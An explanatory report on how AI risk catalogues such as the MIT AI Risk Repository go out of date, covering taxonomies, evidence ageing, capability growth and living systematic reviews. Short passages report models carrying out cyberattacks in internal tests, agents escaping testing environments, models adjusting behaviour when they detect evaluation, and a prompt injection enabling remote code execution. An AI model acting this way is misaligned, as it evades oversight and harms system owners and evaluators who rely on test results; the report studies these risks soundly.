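# Keeping AI risk catalogues up to date as AI capabilities change

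## What AI risk catalogues are and how they go out of date

An AI risk catalogue is a published list of AI risks, sorted into categories, with or without the evidence for each. Catalogues range from a few pages of a government discussion paper to a public spreadsheet with more than a thousand entries. The set of categories, with their definitions and hierarchy, is the catalogue's taxonomy. A shared taxonomy is useful because people who write about AI risk often use the same word for different things. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which can refer to the risk of a model leaking personal details from its training data or to citizens' freedom from government surveillance. The paper adds that it is also common for people to use different names for the same risk.

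A catalogue lists the risks people have named. To learn how good the evidence is for any of them, a reader needs an evidence synthesis, which is a study that finds, appraises and combines existing research by stated methods. The best-known kind is the systematic review, in which researchers decide beforehand what to ask, where to search and which studies to include, so that another team could repeat the work. Catalogues and evidence syntheses overlap, since researchers can compile a catalogue by systematic review, and evidence reports also sort risks into categories. For example, the interim International AI Safety Report of 2024, which draws together research on general-purpose AI, grouped risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risk.

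Policymakers use AI risk catalogues to specify what vague words like "harm" mean in regulation. Auditors use them to structure audits, developers use them as checklists in design reviews, and researchers use them to find neglected topics. Other datasets also borrow their categories. For example, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a project that mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of AI risks, industry sectors and other features. An outdated category can therefore cause problems in the regulations, audits, design reviews and research that rely on it, including other datasets.

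### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository combines existing catalogues of AI risk. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland collect published frameworks, copy out each risk in its original wording, and file it under a common scheme. They define an AI risk broadly, as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with the development or deployment of AI. *The AI Risk Repository*, a 2024 preprint by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, announced the project, and the 2026 journal paper describes its latest version.

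The work began as a systematic review. In April 2024 the team searched seven preprint servers and Scopus, a large index of academic literature. They also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions. This produced 17,288 records. Reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using machine-learning software that put the records most likely to be relevant first and a rule for when to stop. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

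Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose the most suitable published framework and try to code their material with it. They look for themes in whatever does not fit, then add, redefine or rearrange categories, and repeat the cycle until the framework holds all the relevant material. This is quicker than building categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the first framework still shapes how researchers see everything else. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue more generally in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that what looks like objective risk results from human choices about what to name, measure and address.

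Some of the published frameworks described how risks arise, and others described the harm they do. No single scheme could cover both, so the Repository has two taxonomies.

The Causal Taxonomy classifies the origin of each risk by three variables. Entity is whether a decision or action by humans or by an AI system causes the risk. Intent is whether the risk is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each variable also has a third level, "Other", for mixed or unclear entries. A coder chooses one level per variable, which allows 27 combinations. For example, someone using a language model to write fake news for political gain would come under human, intentional and post-deployment.

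The 2026 paper attributes 42% of coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and places 62% after deployment and 13% before. Coders followed the wording of the source, so a risk described as "the model generates…" could count as AI-caused even if the framework's writers blamed the developers. The percentages therefore describe how people write about AI risk and provide little evidence of how often those risks occur.

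The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard or harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
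| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and job quality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
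| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

A risk can belong to several domains (AI-generated disinformation fits both the third and the fourth), but coders assign it only to the most relevant one.

The first six domains come from a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which covered only language models. The team added the seventh because, according to appendices to the preprint by Slattery and colleagues, a first batch of 100 risks included many about system failures and safety that did not fit the 2022 taxonomy. They added a subdomain for AI welfare after a second batch. After coding the remaining 577 risks, they split one subdomain in two because it mixed what AI systems might try to do with what they are able to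 do. The taxonomy had 23 subdomains at launch.

| Version | Date | Risks | Frameworks | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 777 | 43 | 23 |
| 2 | December 2024 | over 1,000 | 56 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 1,612 | 65 | 24 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 1,725 | 74 | 24 |

Version 4 appears to be the latest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the Repository, provides a guide to its website for AI assistants. The guide lists an April 2026 update to a related project, but no release of the Repository after December 2025. Even basic counts are hard to keep consistent. The Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new risk categories for version 4, but the published totals differ by only 113. The Initiative's *About Us* page still gives the version 3 figures, even though it mentions the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

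In sixteen months, the number of entries more than doubled, but only one subdomain was added, for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other. One explanation is that the scheme was sound and new frameworks mostly repeat known risks. There is some evidence for this. Unfair discrimination, for instance, appeared in 63% of the documents in version 3, so many entries must be near-duplicates. The other explanation is that the categories are broad and each risk is assigned to its nearest match, so a new kind of risk can be filed under an existing category without anyone noticing that it is new. The Repository's own data cannot show which explanation is right. In the 2026 paper, Slattery and colleagues write that they have not yet tested whether independent users can reliably place novel risks in their taxonomies.

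### Four ways to go stale

The simplest fault is a missing entry. In 2024 Tang and colleagues published a framework of risks from AI agents that carry out scientific work, such as running experiments on their own. The Repository did not include it until version 4, in December 2025. Until then, anyone using the database as a checklist lacked that framework's entries, though they could have fit into the existing categories.

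Evidence about a risk can also go out of date while the risk's category remains valid. The AI company Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and one of its categories covers models that tamper with an organisation's systems or decision-making. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised its rating for this category from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, including one it had disclosed in June, in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. This problem affects the Repository much less than evidence reports and company risk assessments, because the Repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is.

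A risk category may stop fitting how AI is developed and used. The split between pre-deployment and post-deployment risks works when outsiders are exposed to a model only after a company finishes and releases it. But *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, points to recent incidents in which autonomous AI agents escaped their testing environments. If such an agent damaged someone else's computers, that would by definition be a pre-deployment risk, alongside flaws like bad code and incomplete training data. To the owner of the computers, it would look just like an attack by a released system. It is also unclear whether heavy in-house use counts as deployment. SC Media reports that Anthropic's researchers were using a new model to write software and automate engineering while it still had only a working name. Slattery and colleagues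 concede in their 2026 paper that the timing categories are a simplification, because developers now retrain and update models continually.

Like the Repository, AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database) widened its scope to whole applications, agents and multi-agent systems, on the grounds that many consequential failures now happen at the system level. One of its new reports covers a prompt injection (instructions slipped into the text a model reads) that let an attacker run code remotely through an AI application.

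Finally, a catalogue may include a category that nobody needs. While building the Causal Taxonomy, the Repository team had an "environmental" level under Intent for risks from circumstances with no intentional actor. Coders found that they used it only to record that an actor was absent, and that "unintentional" would have covered every case. The team removed it from Intent before launch. The Repository has had no net loss of subdomains since launch, so it offers few lessons about removing a category that other people already use. Rare use alone is a poor reason to remove a category. For example, AI welfare appears in only 3% of the included frameworks, and the team regards that as a gap in the frameworks.

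### Delay from the sources

A catalogue built from published frameworks is slow to include new risks. Before a new risk can reach the Repository, somebody has to notice it and publish a framework that includes it. Someone then has to suggest the document to the team or find it in a search, after which the team screens it, extracts and codes the risks, and issues a release. Of the nine frameworks added in December 2025, four dated from 2025, four from 2024 and one from 2023, a British government paper on frontier AI written for that year's AI Safety Summit. The oldest of the 13 documents added a year earlier dated from 2018 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Updates*, 2024).

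The lag is longer than publication dates suggest, because frameworks also draw on earlier evidence. Two of the nine were built from past incidents, 499 in one case and 135 in the other. The Repository's admission rules can add to the delay. They exclude commentaries, documents in languages other than English, and documents about a single category of risk, so a new danger reported in a paper of its own may not enter the Repository until another author includes it in a broader framework. The team seems to apply the single-category rule somewhat flexibly, since it has admitted frameworks on harm to animals and on robots. An incident report that proposes no classification would still be excluded, however alarming it was. The Repository will also lack any risk that is absent from all the frameworks, a limitation that Slattery and colleagues state in the preprint.

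More frequent releases would shorten only the last part of this chain.

### Content updates and category changes

Maintainers can repair a catalogue with a content update, which adds or corrects entries without changing the categories, or with a category change, which adds, splits, merges, redefines or retires a category. Content updates fix missing entries and outdated evidence, while category changes fix badly placed boundaries and useless categories. For its domains, Version 4 of the Repository was a content update, since it added nine frameworks and kept the same 24 subdomains. Version 3 did both, adding nine frameworks and the multi-agent subdomain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative made a similar distinction in its plans for 2025, which treated adding frameworks as routine and adding or removing categories as a "stretch goal".

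After a content update, every old code keeps its meaning, and a company that has matched its safety controls to the 24 subdomains only has to look at the new rows. After a category change, the old rows need checking too. With a new subdomain for multi-agent risks, someone has to decide whether earlier entries about interacting AI systems should move there, and anyone who counts risks by subdomain has to know whether they did. The same problem affects a related scale that rates the harm done in AI incidents. Its maintainers started from ten types of harm and added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. Incidents rated on the original ten types have no ratings for the three new ones until someone reviews them again.

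Category changes can be easy to overlook because the number of categories may stay the same. In the April 2025 preprint, "Other" under Entity meant that the cause was something else or was ambiguous. The 2026 paper redefines it to include risks that arise from the interaction between humans and AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the Repository's website, gives the version 4 counts but keeps the older wording. It also numbers fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons as 4.3, the reverse of the paper. Renumbering is not a category change by the definition above, but a user who stores only the paper's number and looks it up on the website will file a weapons risk under fraud.

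## How fast the evidence ages

How much upkeep a catalogue needs depends partly on how quickly its evidence goes out of date. Medical researchers have measured this for systematic reviews, and their results give a baseline for AI.

### Medical reviews

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) looked for later evidence important enough to justify updating any of 100 systematic reviews from 1995 to 2005. Each review combined the results of trials of a drug, device or procedure. The median review covered 13 studies and 2,663 participants.

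*Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (2007) sets out the team's criteria, some of which were numerical. The researchers added new trials to the original calculation and counted a review as out of date if a primary outcome, or any result about deaths, gained or lost statistical significance. They also counted it as out of date if the size of the effect changed by at least half, for example if a treatment that had seemed to cut deaths by 30% now seemed to cut them by 10%. They ignored borderline shifts in significance, such as a p-value moving from 0.041 to 0.059.

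Other criteria concerned the reviews' conclusions. The team placed each conclusion on a five-point scale from "definitely effective" to "definitely ineffective", then compared it with major new trials, newer pooled analyses, clinical guidelines and textbooks. A one-point shift counted as a major change. A two-point shift, evidence of serious harm, or evidence of a clearly better treatment counted as potentially invalidating, meaning that clinicians should no longer act on the review. A review could also count as out of date while its main conclusion still held, for instance if the treatment turned out to help children as well as adults.

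By these criteria, 57 of the 100 reviews went out of date while the team was following them. Leaving out the other 43 would have made reviews look shorter-lived than they are, so Shojania and colleagues used survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event and accounts for cases where it has not happened yet. The median review lasted 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6), but 23% were out of date within two years of publication, 15% within one year, and 7% on the day they came out.

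If reviews went out of date at a constant rate after publication, a median of 5.5 years would imply a rate of ln 2 / 5.5, or 0.126 a year. The share out of date after *t* years would then be 1 − e^(−0.126*t*). This is close to the observed share at two years but too low at one year, and it is zero at publication, when some reviews were already out of date.

The obvious explanation is that a review starts to age when its authors stop searching for studies, well before publication. The last column below therefore counts age from the final search. The rate of ageing and the delay between search and publication are chosen to match the observed figures at publication and at 5.5 years.

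| Time since publication | Observed | Constant rate from publication | Constant rate from last search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0% | 7% (fitted) |
| 1 year | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| 2 years | 23% | 22% | 26% |
| 5.5 years | 50% | 50% (fitted) | 50% (fitted) |

The fit implies a rate of 0.113 a year and a delay of 7.7 months between search and publication. The delay is realistic, since *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* reports a median of 8.0 months for 300 reviews indexed between 2009 and 2011.

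The match is partly luck, because the rate was not really constant and reviews seem to have aged slowly at first. Only 4% of Shojania's reviews went out of date within a year of the last search and 11% within two years, while the fitted model predicts 11% and 20%. The 4% figure also means that at least three of the seven reviews that were out of date at publication were published more than a year after their last search.

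The average varies widely between subjects. Reviews on cardiovascular topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of others, and reviews whose original studies disagreed with each other at about twice the rate. For fields that publish a lot, *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a suggested median of just under three years.

Reviews also go out of date in Shojania's sense much more often than they turn out to be wrong. Cochrane is an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, and *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* reports that only 3% to 9% of updates to its reviews changed the results and conclusions. This range and Shojania's figure measure different things, since an update made on a fixed schedule may come before there is anything new to add.

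### AI capability figures

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, focused on the most advanced general-purpose systems at the time of writing. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Final report of the IPCC of AI*, OpenAI's o3 model appeared after writing finished in December 2024 but before publication, and it showed striking advances in abstract reasoning.

By October 2025 the report's chair and lead writers thought enough had changed to justify a supplement, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) compared the best scores at the time with those from around the start of the year. The table below adds a coding benchmark from the supplement.

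| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | August to October 2025 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in over 100 fields) | about 5% | about 25% | 400% |
| FrontierMath (problems that take experts hours or days) | about 10% | about 25% | 150% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | about 75% | 85% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software engineering problems) | about 40% | over 60% | over 50% |
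| Length of software task completed half the time | about 40 minutes | over 2 hours | over 200% |

Four of these five figures changed by more than half in under a year. Shojania and colleagues used the same threshold for changes in the size of a treatment effect. The exception is GPQA Diamond, where a score of 75% cannot rise by half, so whether a figure can pass the threshold depends on its scale. The SWE-bench figure was already out of date when it was published. AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* notes that the score had passed 70% since the writers finalised the text.

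The measured pace also depends on the starting date. The First Key Update says task length grew from 18 minutes to over two hours "over the past year", while Bengio, Clare and Prunkl start from 40 minutes in January. Both can be right, but a reader who sees either figure without its date could badly misjudge the pace.

By late 2026 the figures had risen much further. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported task lengths of up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026).

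The 27-hour and earlier two-hour figures are not directly comparable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so they could not measure much longer horizons. METR has since added harder tasks. Other tests have also become too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

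METR's November post puts the doubling time of the horizon at about 3.6 months. After a delay of *m* months, the best horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6):

- A year's delay allows 3.3 doublings, or roughly a tenfold increase.
- The eight months that a typical medical review spends between search and publication would allow an increase of almost five times.
- A 50% increase takes only 2.1 months. By Shojania's threshold, a time horizon would go out of date in about two months, compared with 5.5 years for the median medical review.

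This is close to a worst case. Time horizons are measured largely on software tasks, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where checking is harder. The rate can also change. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year, or a doubling every 7.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

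A medical review usually ages because researchers learn more about the same drug, whereas an AI capability figure ages because a better model comes out, even though the figure may still be accurate for the old model. The closest medical equivalent is the arrival of a better treatment. This happens often in AI. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index of model capability for about a year after March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months.

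### The age of the models in published studies

Evidence reports and risk frameworks draw on published research, which is often about old models by the time it appears. The largest measurement of how old those models are comes from medicine. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026. When a title or abstract named models they could date, they measured the time from the newest model's release to the study's publication. The mean gap rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026.

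Some increase was inevitable, because a model family with no new releases gets three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the same mix of families as in 2023, the mean would have reached almost 33 months. They switched to newer models, but too slowly to stop the mean from rising.

The most rigorous studies tested some of the oldest models. The median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) found a similar contrast among 40 studies from a range of fields. The median age of the newest model each study tested was 395 days for journal articles, 56 days for preprints and 281 days overall. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so these numbers do not describe research as a whole. Only three of the 40 had clearly rerun any of their tests on a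 successor model.

Researchers disagree more about the cause of the gap than about the gap itself. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag because of which models researchers choose to test, and that trial length matters little. Among studies of model families that were still getting new releases, trials were no further behind than other study designs. But 62% of trials had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

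This argument is weaker than it looks. Only 22 trials fell into the group with current families. More seriously, the method assumes that a study naming a family used the newest version available at publication. It would treat a trial that tested GPT-4 in 2023 and came out in 2025 as having used the latest GPT-4 release of 2025, so a slow trial in this group would not look slow. A long trial also gives a developer more time to discontinue the model.

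*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. For the 12,668 that could be scored, it compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index, and it was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about eight points apart on that index.

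Most papers did not say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. The result depends heavily on that assumption:

| Assumed date of testing | Median gap to the best model |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 points |
| 180 days earlier | 10.45 points |
| 365 days earlier | 3.83 points |

The top row is in effect the gap a reader faces on publication day. If testing took place 180 days earlier, roughly 70% of that gap already existed when the researchers ran their tests, and the main problem would be their choice of model. If testing took place a year earlier, about three quarters of the gap arose afterwards, and the main problem would be delay. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap at testing was 3.52 points. This suggests that delay is the main problem, but authors who report their dates may also be more careful in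 choosing models. It is still unclear how much each cause contributes, and faster publication would help only with delay.

Delays also add up. If an evidence synthesis takes eight months from search to publication and relies on papers whose newest model was already 281 days old, its readers would be reading about models about 17 months old. At METR's doubling time, the best time horizon would have grown by a factor of more than 25 over those 17 months. This is only an illustration, since it combines medians from unrelated samples.

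Old evidence also becomes harder to check. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical papers. In 42% of cases, the developer had withdrawn the model by publication (2.9%) or was due to do so within two years. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody can exactly rerun a study that used it, although this does not make the study's findings wrong. Models with openly available weights avoid the problem, but they made up only 12% of mentions.

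### What lasts longer

An AI risk catalogue is not necessarily obsolete after a few months. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the best models' success rate at writing working exploits for real software vulnerabilities in one attempt rose from under 10% to almost 30%. A catalogue that gave the first figure would have needed to correct it, but could have kept the category of AI-assisted cyberattacks and the argument behind it, that the skills needed to find and fix security flaws are also useful for attacking them. If anything, the new figure strengthened that argument.

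An assessment that a risk is low because models cannot do something goes out of date quickly, even if it contains no numbers, because the next release may be able to do it. By contrast, a finding that models can do something usually remains true.

Some causal arguments can also fail. Developers often use a model's behaviour in tests to predict how it will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can now recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, at least in laboratory studies and developers' own evaluations. Where that happens, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

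The wording of a finding also affects how long it stays accurate. Iacono points out that a sentence saying GPT-4o achieved 68% in September 2024 stays true, while one saying that large language models achieve 68% does not. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general. Such claims can end up in the MIT AI Risk Repository because it keeps the original wording.

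Findings about people and methods probably last longer than performance scores. Reiter argues in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (2026) that performance claims are valid for only a few months. Reiter was most interested in one recent paper's evidence that simulated users are a poor substitute for experiments with real people. Iacono likewise expects findings about trust, learning and workplace adoption to age slowly, but has not tested this.

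The table below applies this to the contents of AI risk catalogues and evidence reports. Only the first three rows rest mainly on measurements.

| Content | Likely life | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is best | Months | Measured by Epoch AI |
| Benchmark scores and time horizons | Months | Measured, mostly in coding, mathematics and science |
| Ability to rerun a test on the same commercial model | Often under two years | Measured by Wolfrath and colleagues in biomedicine |
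| Claims that AI cannot do something | Months | Judgement, based on the rise in scores |
| How a product behaves, including what it refuses to do | Months | Judgement; Iacono proposes the same |
| Ratings of likelihood or severity | Months to a few years | Judgement; depends on how far the rating relies on current capabilities |
| Typical errors and their causes | Varies | Judgement; errors may persist as scores improve |
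| Effects on people and institutions | Years | Judgement; Iacono proposes the same |
| Explanations of how a harm comes about | Years | Judgement; shorter if they assume a limit on what AI can do |
| Risk categories and definitions | Years | Judgement; the Repository's have changed little, though their breadth may be one reason |

Evidence reports contain more short-lived content than the Repository does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, on the grounds that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. Evidence about the frontier also goes out of date fastest, so each page of the report probably needs correcting more often than a page of a broader report would.

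## How a living review works, step by step

Medical researchers developed the living review for subjects where evidence goes out of date faster than reviews are ordinarily updated. It is a systematic review whose authors continually search for relevant new evidence and add it as it appears. Most of the procedure would suit an AI risk catalogue. The main exception is the rule for deciding when new evidence matters, which only works if the review has a conclusion that the evidence could change.

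### Origins

Cochrane's founders intended its reviews to change with the evidence. The aim goes back to the Oxford Database of Perinatal Trials, an earlier project that planned a library of trial overviews "updated when new data become available". Cochrane (2019) concedes in *Guidance for the production and publication of Cochrane living systematic reviews* that keeping every review current has proved impossible. Its reviews often take more than a year to complete, and authors update them infrequently.

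Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Living Systematic Reviews*, proposed a way to keep some systematic reviews up to date. They cited an analysis of 792 study reports on neurotrauma, which found median delays of 2.5 to 6.5 years between a study's publication and its inclusion in a systematic review. Other researchers were working on ways to identify the reviews that most needed updating. Elliott and colleagues thought this would never be enough, because each update still meant assembling a team of authors and waiting months for publication. They wanted a standing team to work continuously at a moderate pace and publish the results in an online document that the team could change whenever necessary.

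They also warned that repeating a statistical test as data accumulate raises the risk of a false positive. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of finding an effect anyway. That chance rises to about 14% over five equally spaced tests and 19% over ten. Sequential methods set a stricter threshold for each test so that the overall risk stays at 5%. Elliott and colleagues note that these methods are controversial, because an estimate that becomes widely known when it crosses a threshold may be biased. They describe an alternative, a Bayesian analysis whose prior assumptions make it harder to reach a firm conclusion from the first few studies.

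Cochrane uses the definition of a living review that Elliott, Synnot and colleagues gave in their 2017 paper *Living systematic review*. It published five pilot reviews in 2017 and 2018. Three were about anticoagulant drugs for people with cancer, one about getting young children to eat more fruit and vegetables, and one about delayed antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections. The December 2019 guidance drew on these pilots and replaced an interim version from April 2017.

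Cochrane does not appear to have revised the guidance since, although it expected to. F1000Research's instructions for authors, *How to Publish*, refer authors to this guidance to decide whether a topic suits a living review. Cochrane has also announced a new framework for deciding when to update a review, but it covers Cochrane reviews in general.

### Three conditions for a living review

Cochrane treats living mode as a way of updating a review, not a separate type of review, so a review can enter it and later leave. A review should enter living mode only if it meets three conditions.

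First, the review's question must be a particular priority for people making decisions. Authors can judge this by how often readers download or cite an existing review, but ideally somebody is waiting to use the answer, such as a panel writing a clinical guideline.

Second, the existing evidence must leave important uncertainty. Cochrane rates certainty with a system called GRADE, and new studies are unlikely to change a conclusion that already has the top rating.

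Third, new evidence that is likely to affect the conclusions must be on its way. Authors can check for it in clinical trial registries, which list planned and ongoing trials. A busy field is not enough by itself, since new studies might only confirm what was already known.

Even when a topic meets all three criteria, the team has to be able to keep updating the review. Cochrane advises teams to estimate the monthly workload and to find a project manager, an information specialist (an expert in searching databases) and at least two authors who can screen records every month. Cochrane also asks whether the authors would hand over the review if they could no longer maintain it.

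### The protocol and the baseline review

The authors begin with a protocol, a public plan for the review. They have to state the usual methods, along with how often they will search, when they will add new evidence, when they will reconsider their methods, and what would end living mode. They also decide what to do with old material, such as results for a drug that has lost its licence.

The rule for adding evidence is the hardest of these to write. Authors can try to predict whether a new study would change the conclusions, or they can add its data and rerun the analysis to find out. Either way, they need to say how large a change matters. Shojania and colleagues counted a 50% change in effect size as important in their research, but Cochrane notes that nobody has established numerical thresholds for living reviews. Cochrane suggests also considering whether the certainty rating or the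 direction of the effect has changed, and whether the new evidence covers a serious harm, a treatment or a group of patients missing from the review. When authors expect a lot of new evidence, they can update at fixed intervals instead.

Next the authors produce the baseline review, an ordinary Cochrane review with a full search, full analysis and peer review. Living mode starts when it is published. A team with few records to screen can begin monthly searches straight after the baseline search, so that it already knows what new research has appeared by the time the review comes out. A team with a larger topic may prefer to finish the baseline first and deal with the backlog afterwards.

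### Searching and screening each month

Every month, the information specialist searches three large databases of medical research and two trial registries. The specialist can search other sources, such as regulators' websites and conference proceedings, less often. The specialist removes duplicates, including records the team screened in earlier months, and sends the rest to the authors. Two authors then decide which studies belong in the review. The team logs each search and the decision on every record.

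Software has helped with this stage for years. Databases can email new results for a saved search, and Cochrane has a classifier that recognises randomised trials and cuts the number of records to screen by around 30%. Cochrane suggests considering the classifier when a search returns about 100 records or more a month. For smaller searches, using it may take more work than it saves.

The broadest survey of these tools is itself a living review. Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI*, found 24 studies that used or developed automated tools for living reviews or similar work. The studies involved 34 tools, of which 12 worked without human intervention and 22 needed a person at important points. Some tools covered more than one stage:

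| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Searching and screening | 18 |
| Extracting data and assessing risk of bias | 20 |
| Combining and analysing results | 10 |
| Publishing the update | 1 |

The two most important measures for screening are recall, the share of relevant studies that a tool finds, and precision, the share of the studies it selects that are relevant. Mean recall across nine of the studies was 96.24%, so a tool with average recall would miss about one relevant study in 27. Precision ranged from 0.2% to 100%. A tool with low precision can still be useful because people can discard the irrelevant records afterwards. The tool with the lowest precision saved an estimated 2 to 13 hours of screening.

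The recall figure is too rough to justify two decimal places. It gives small and large studies equal weight, uses the midpoint when a study reported a range, and combines eight studies of screening with one of data extraction. The individual results that Song and colleagues list in the article average about 97%. Their search ended in April 2025, at least nine months before publication, so the survey covers few tools built on large language models and none built on current ones.

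### What language models can do

The most ambitious test so far is of otto-SR, a system based on large language models. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al.) compared it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews and 4,495 data points from seven reviews.

| Task | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies found (recall) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
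| Irrelevant records correctly rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

They then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, a complete issue of Cochrane's database. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals, and wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. In the new analyses, two reviews gained statistically significant results and one lost significance. Cao's conference abstract of May 2026 adds that the system processed 146,276 records in two days, which would take one person about 12 years.

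This is strong evidence that searching and screening no longer have to be the slow part of an update, but weaker evidence that updates can run without people. Price (2025) reported in *Research Article (preprint): "Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models"* that the first version of the preprint described an end-to-end system that ran from the initial search to analysis. The revised version describes automating screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment, with two people checking the system's output before it went into the new analyses. The 12 updated reviews therefore came from software and human checkers together. Some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, so they may not all be human errors.

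The checking can be a lot of work. Even if the system rejects 97.9% of irrelevant records, about 3,000 irrelevant records out of 146,276 would get through, alongside 114 eligible studies. Other teams cannot yet try the system because it had not been publicly released as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*.

Results also depend on the model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) tested three models on five reviews. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of eligible studies in every review. Qwen 2.5 saved the most work but found only 77% to 89% of them. All three models were more than a year old when the results came out, so newer ones may well do better.

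Errors are most likely where the rules need interpretation. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025), which tested screening within a living review, notes that in earlier studies models had trouble with nuanced criteria and borderline cases. Models might also favour randomised trials over observational studies if trials were more common in their training data, even when both were eligible.

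Other mistakes can arise after screening. If two papers describe the same trial and nobody links them, the analysis will count its patients twice. In NIHR Bristol BRC's *Using automation to streamline living systematic reviews*, Julian Higgins, a specialist in evidence synthesis, says living review tools need more work in several areas, including grouping papers from the same study and matching preprints with their final versions.

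### Who has to check

In November 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four organisations that set standards for evidence synthesis, published a joint position on AI. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes review authors responsible for everything in their review, including any mistakes software makes. They may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity, and a person must oversee it.

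Authors also have to report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, for example about whether a study is eligible or how certain the evidence is. They should give the tool's name and version, the date they used it, their reasons for trusting it and its known limitations. They generally do not need to report using AI to correct spelling or grammar.

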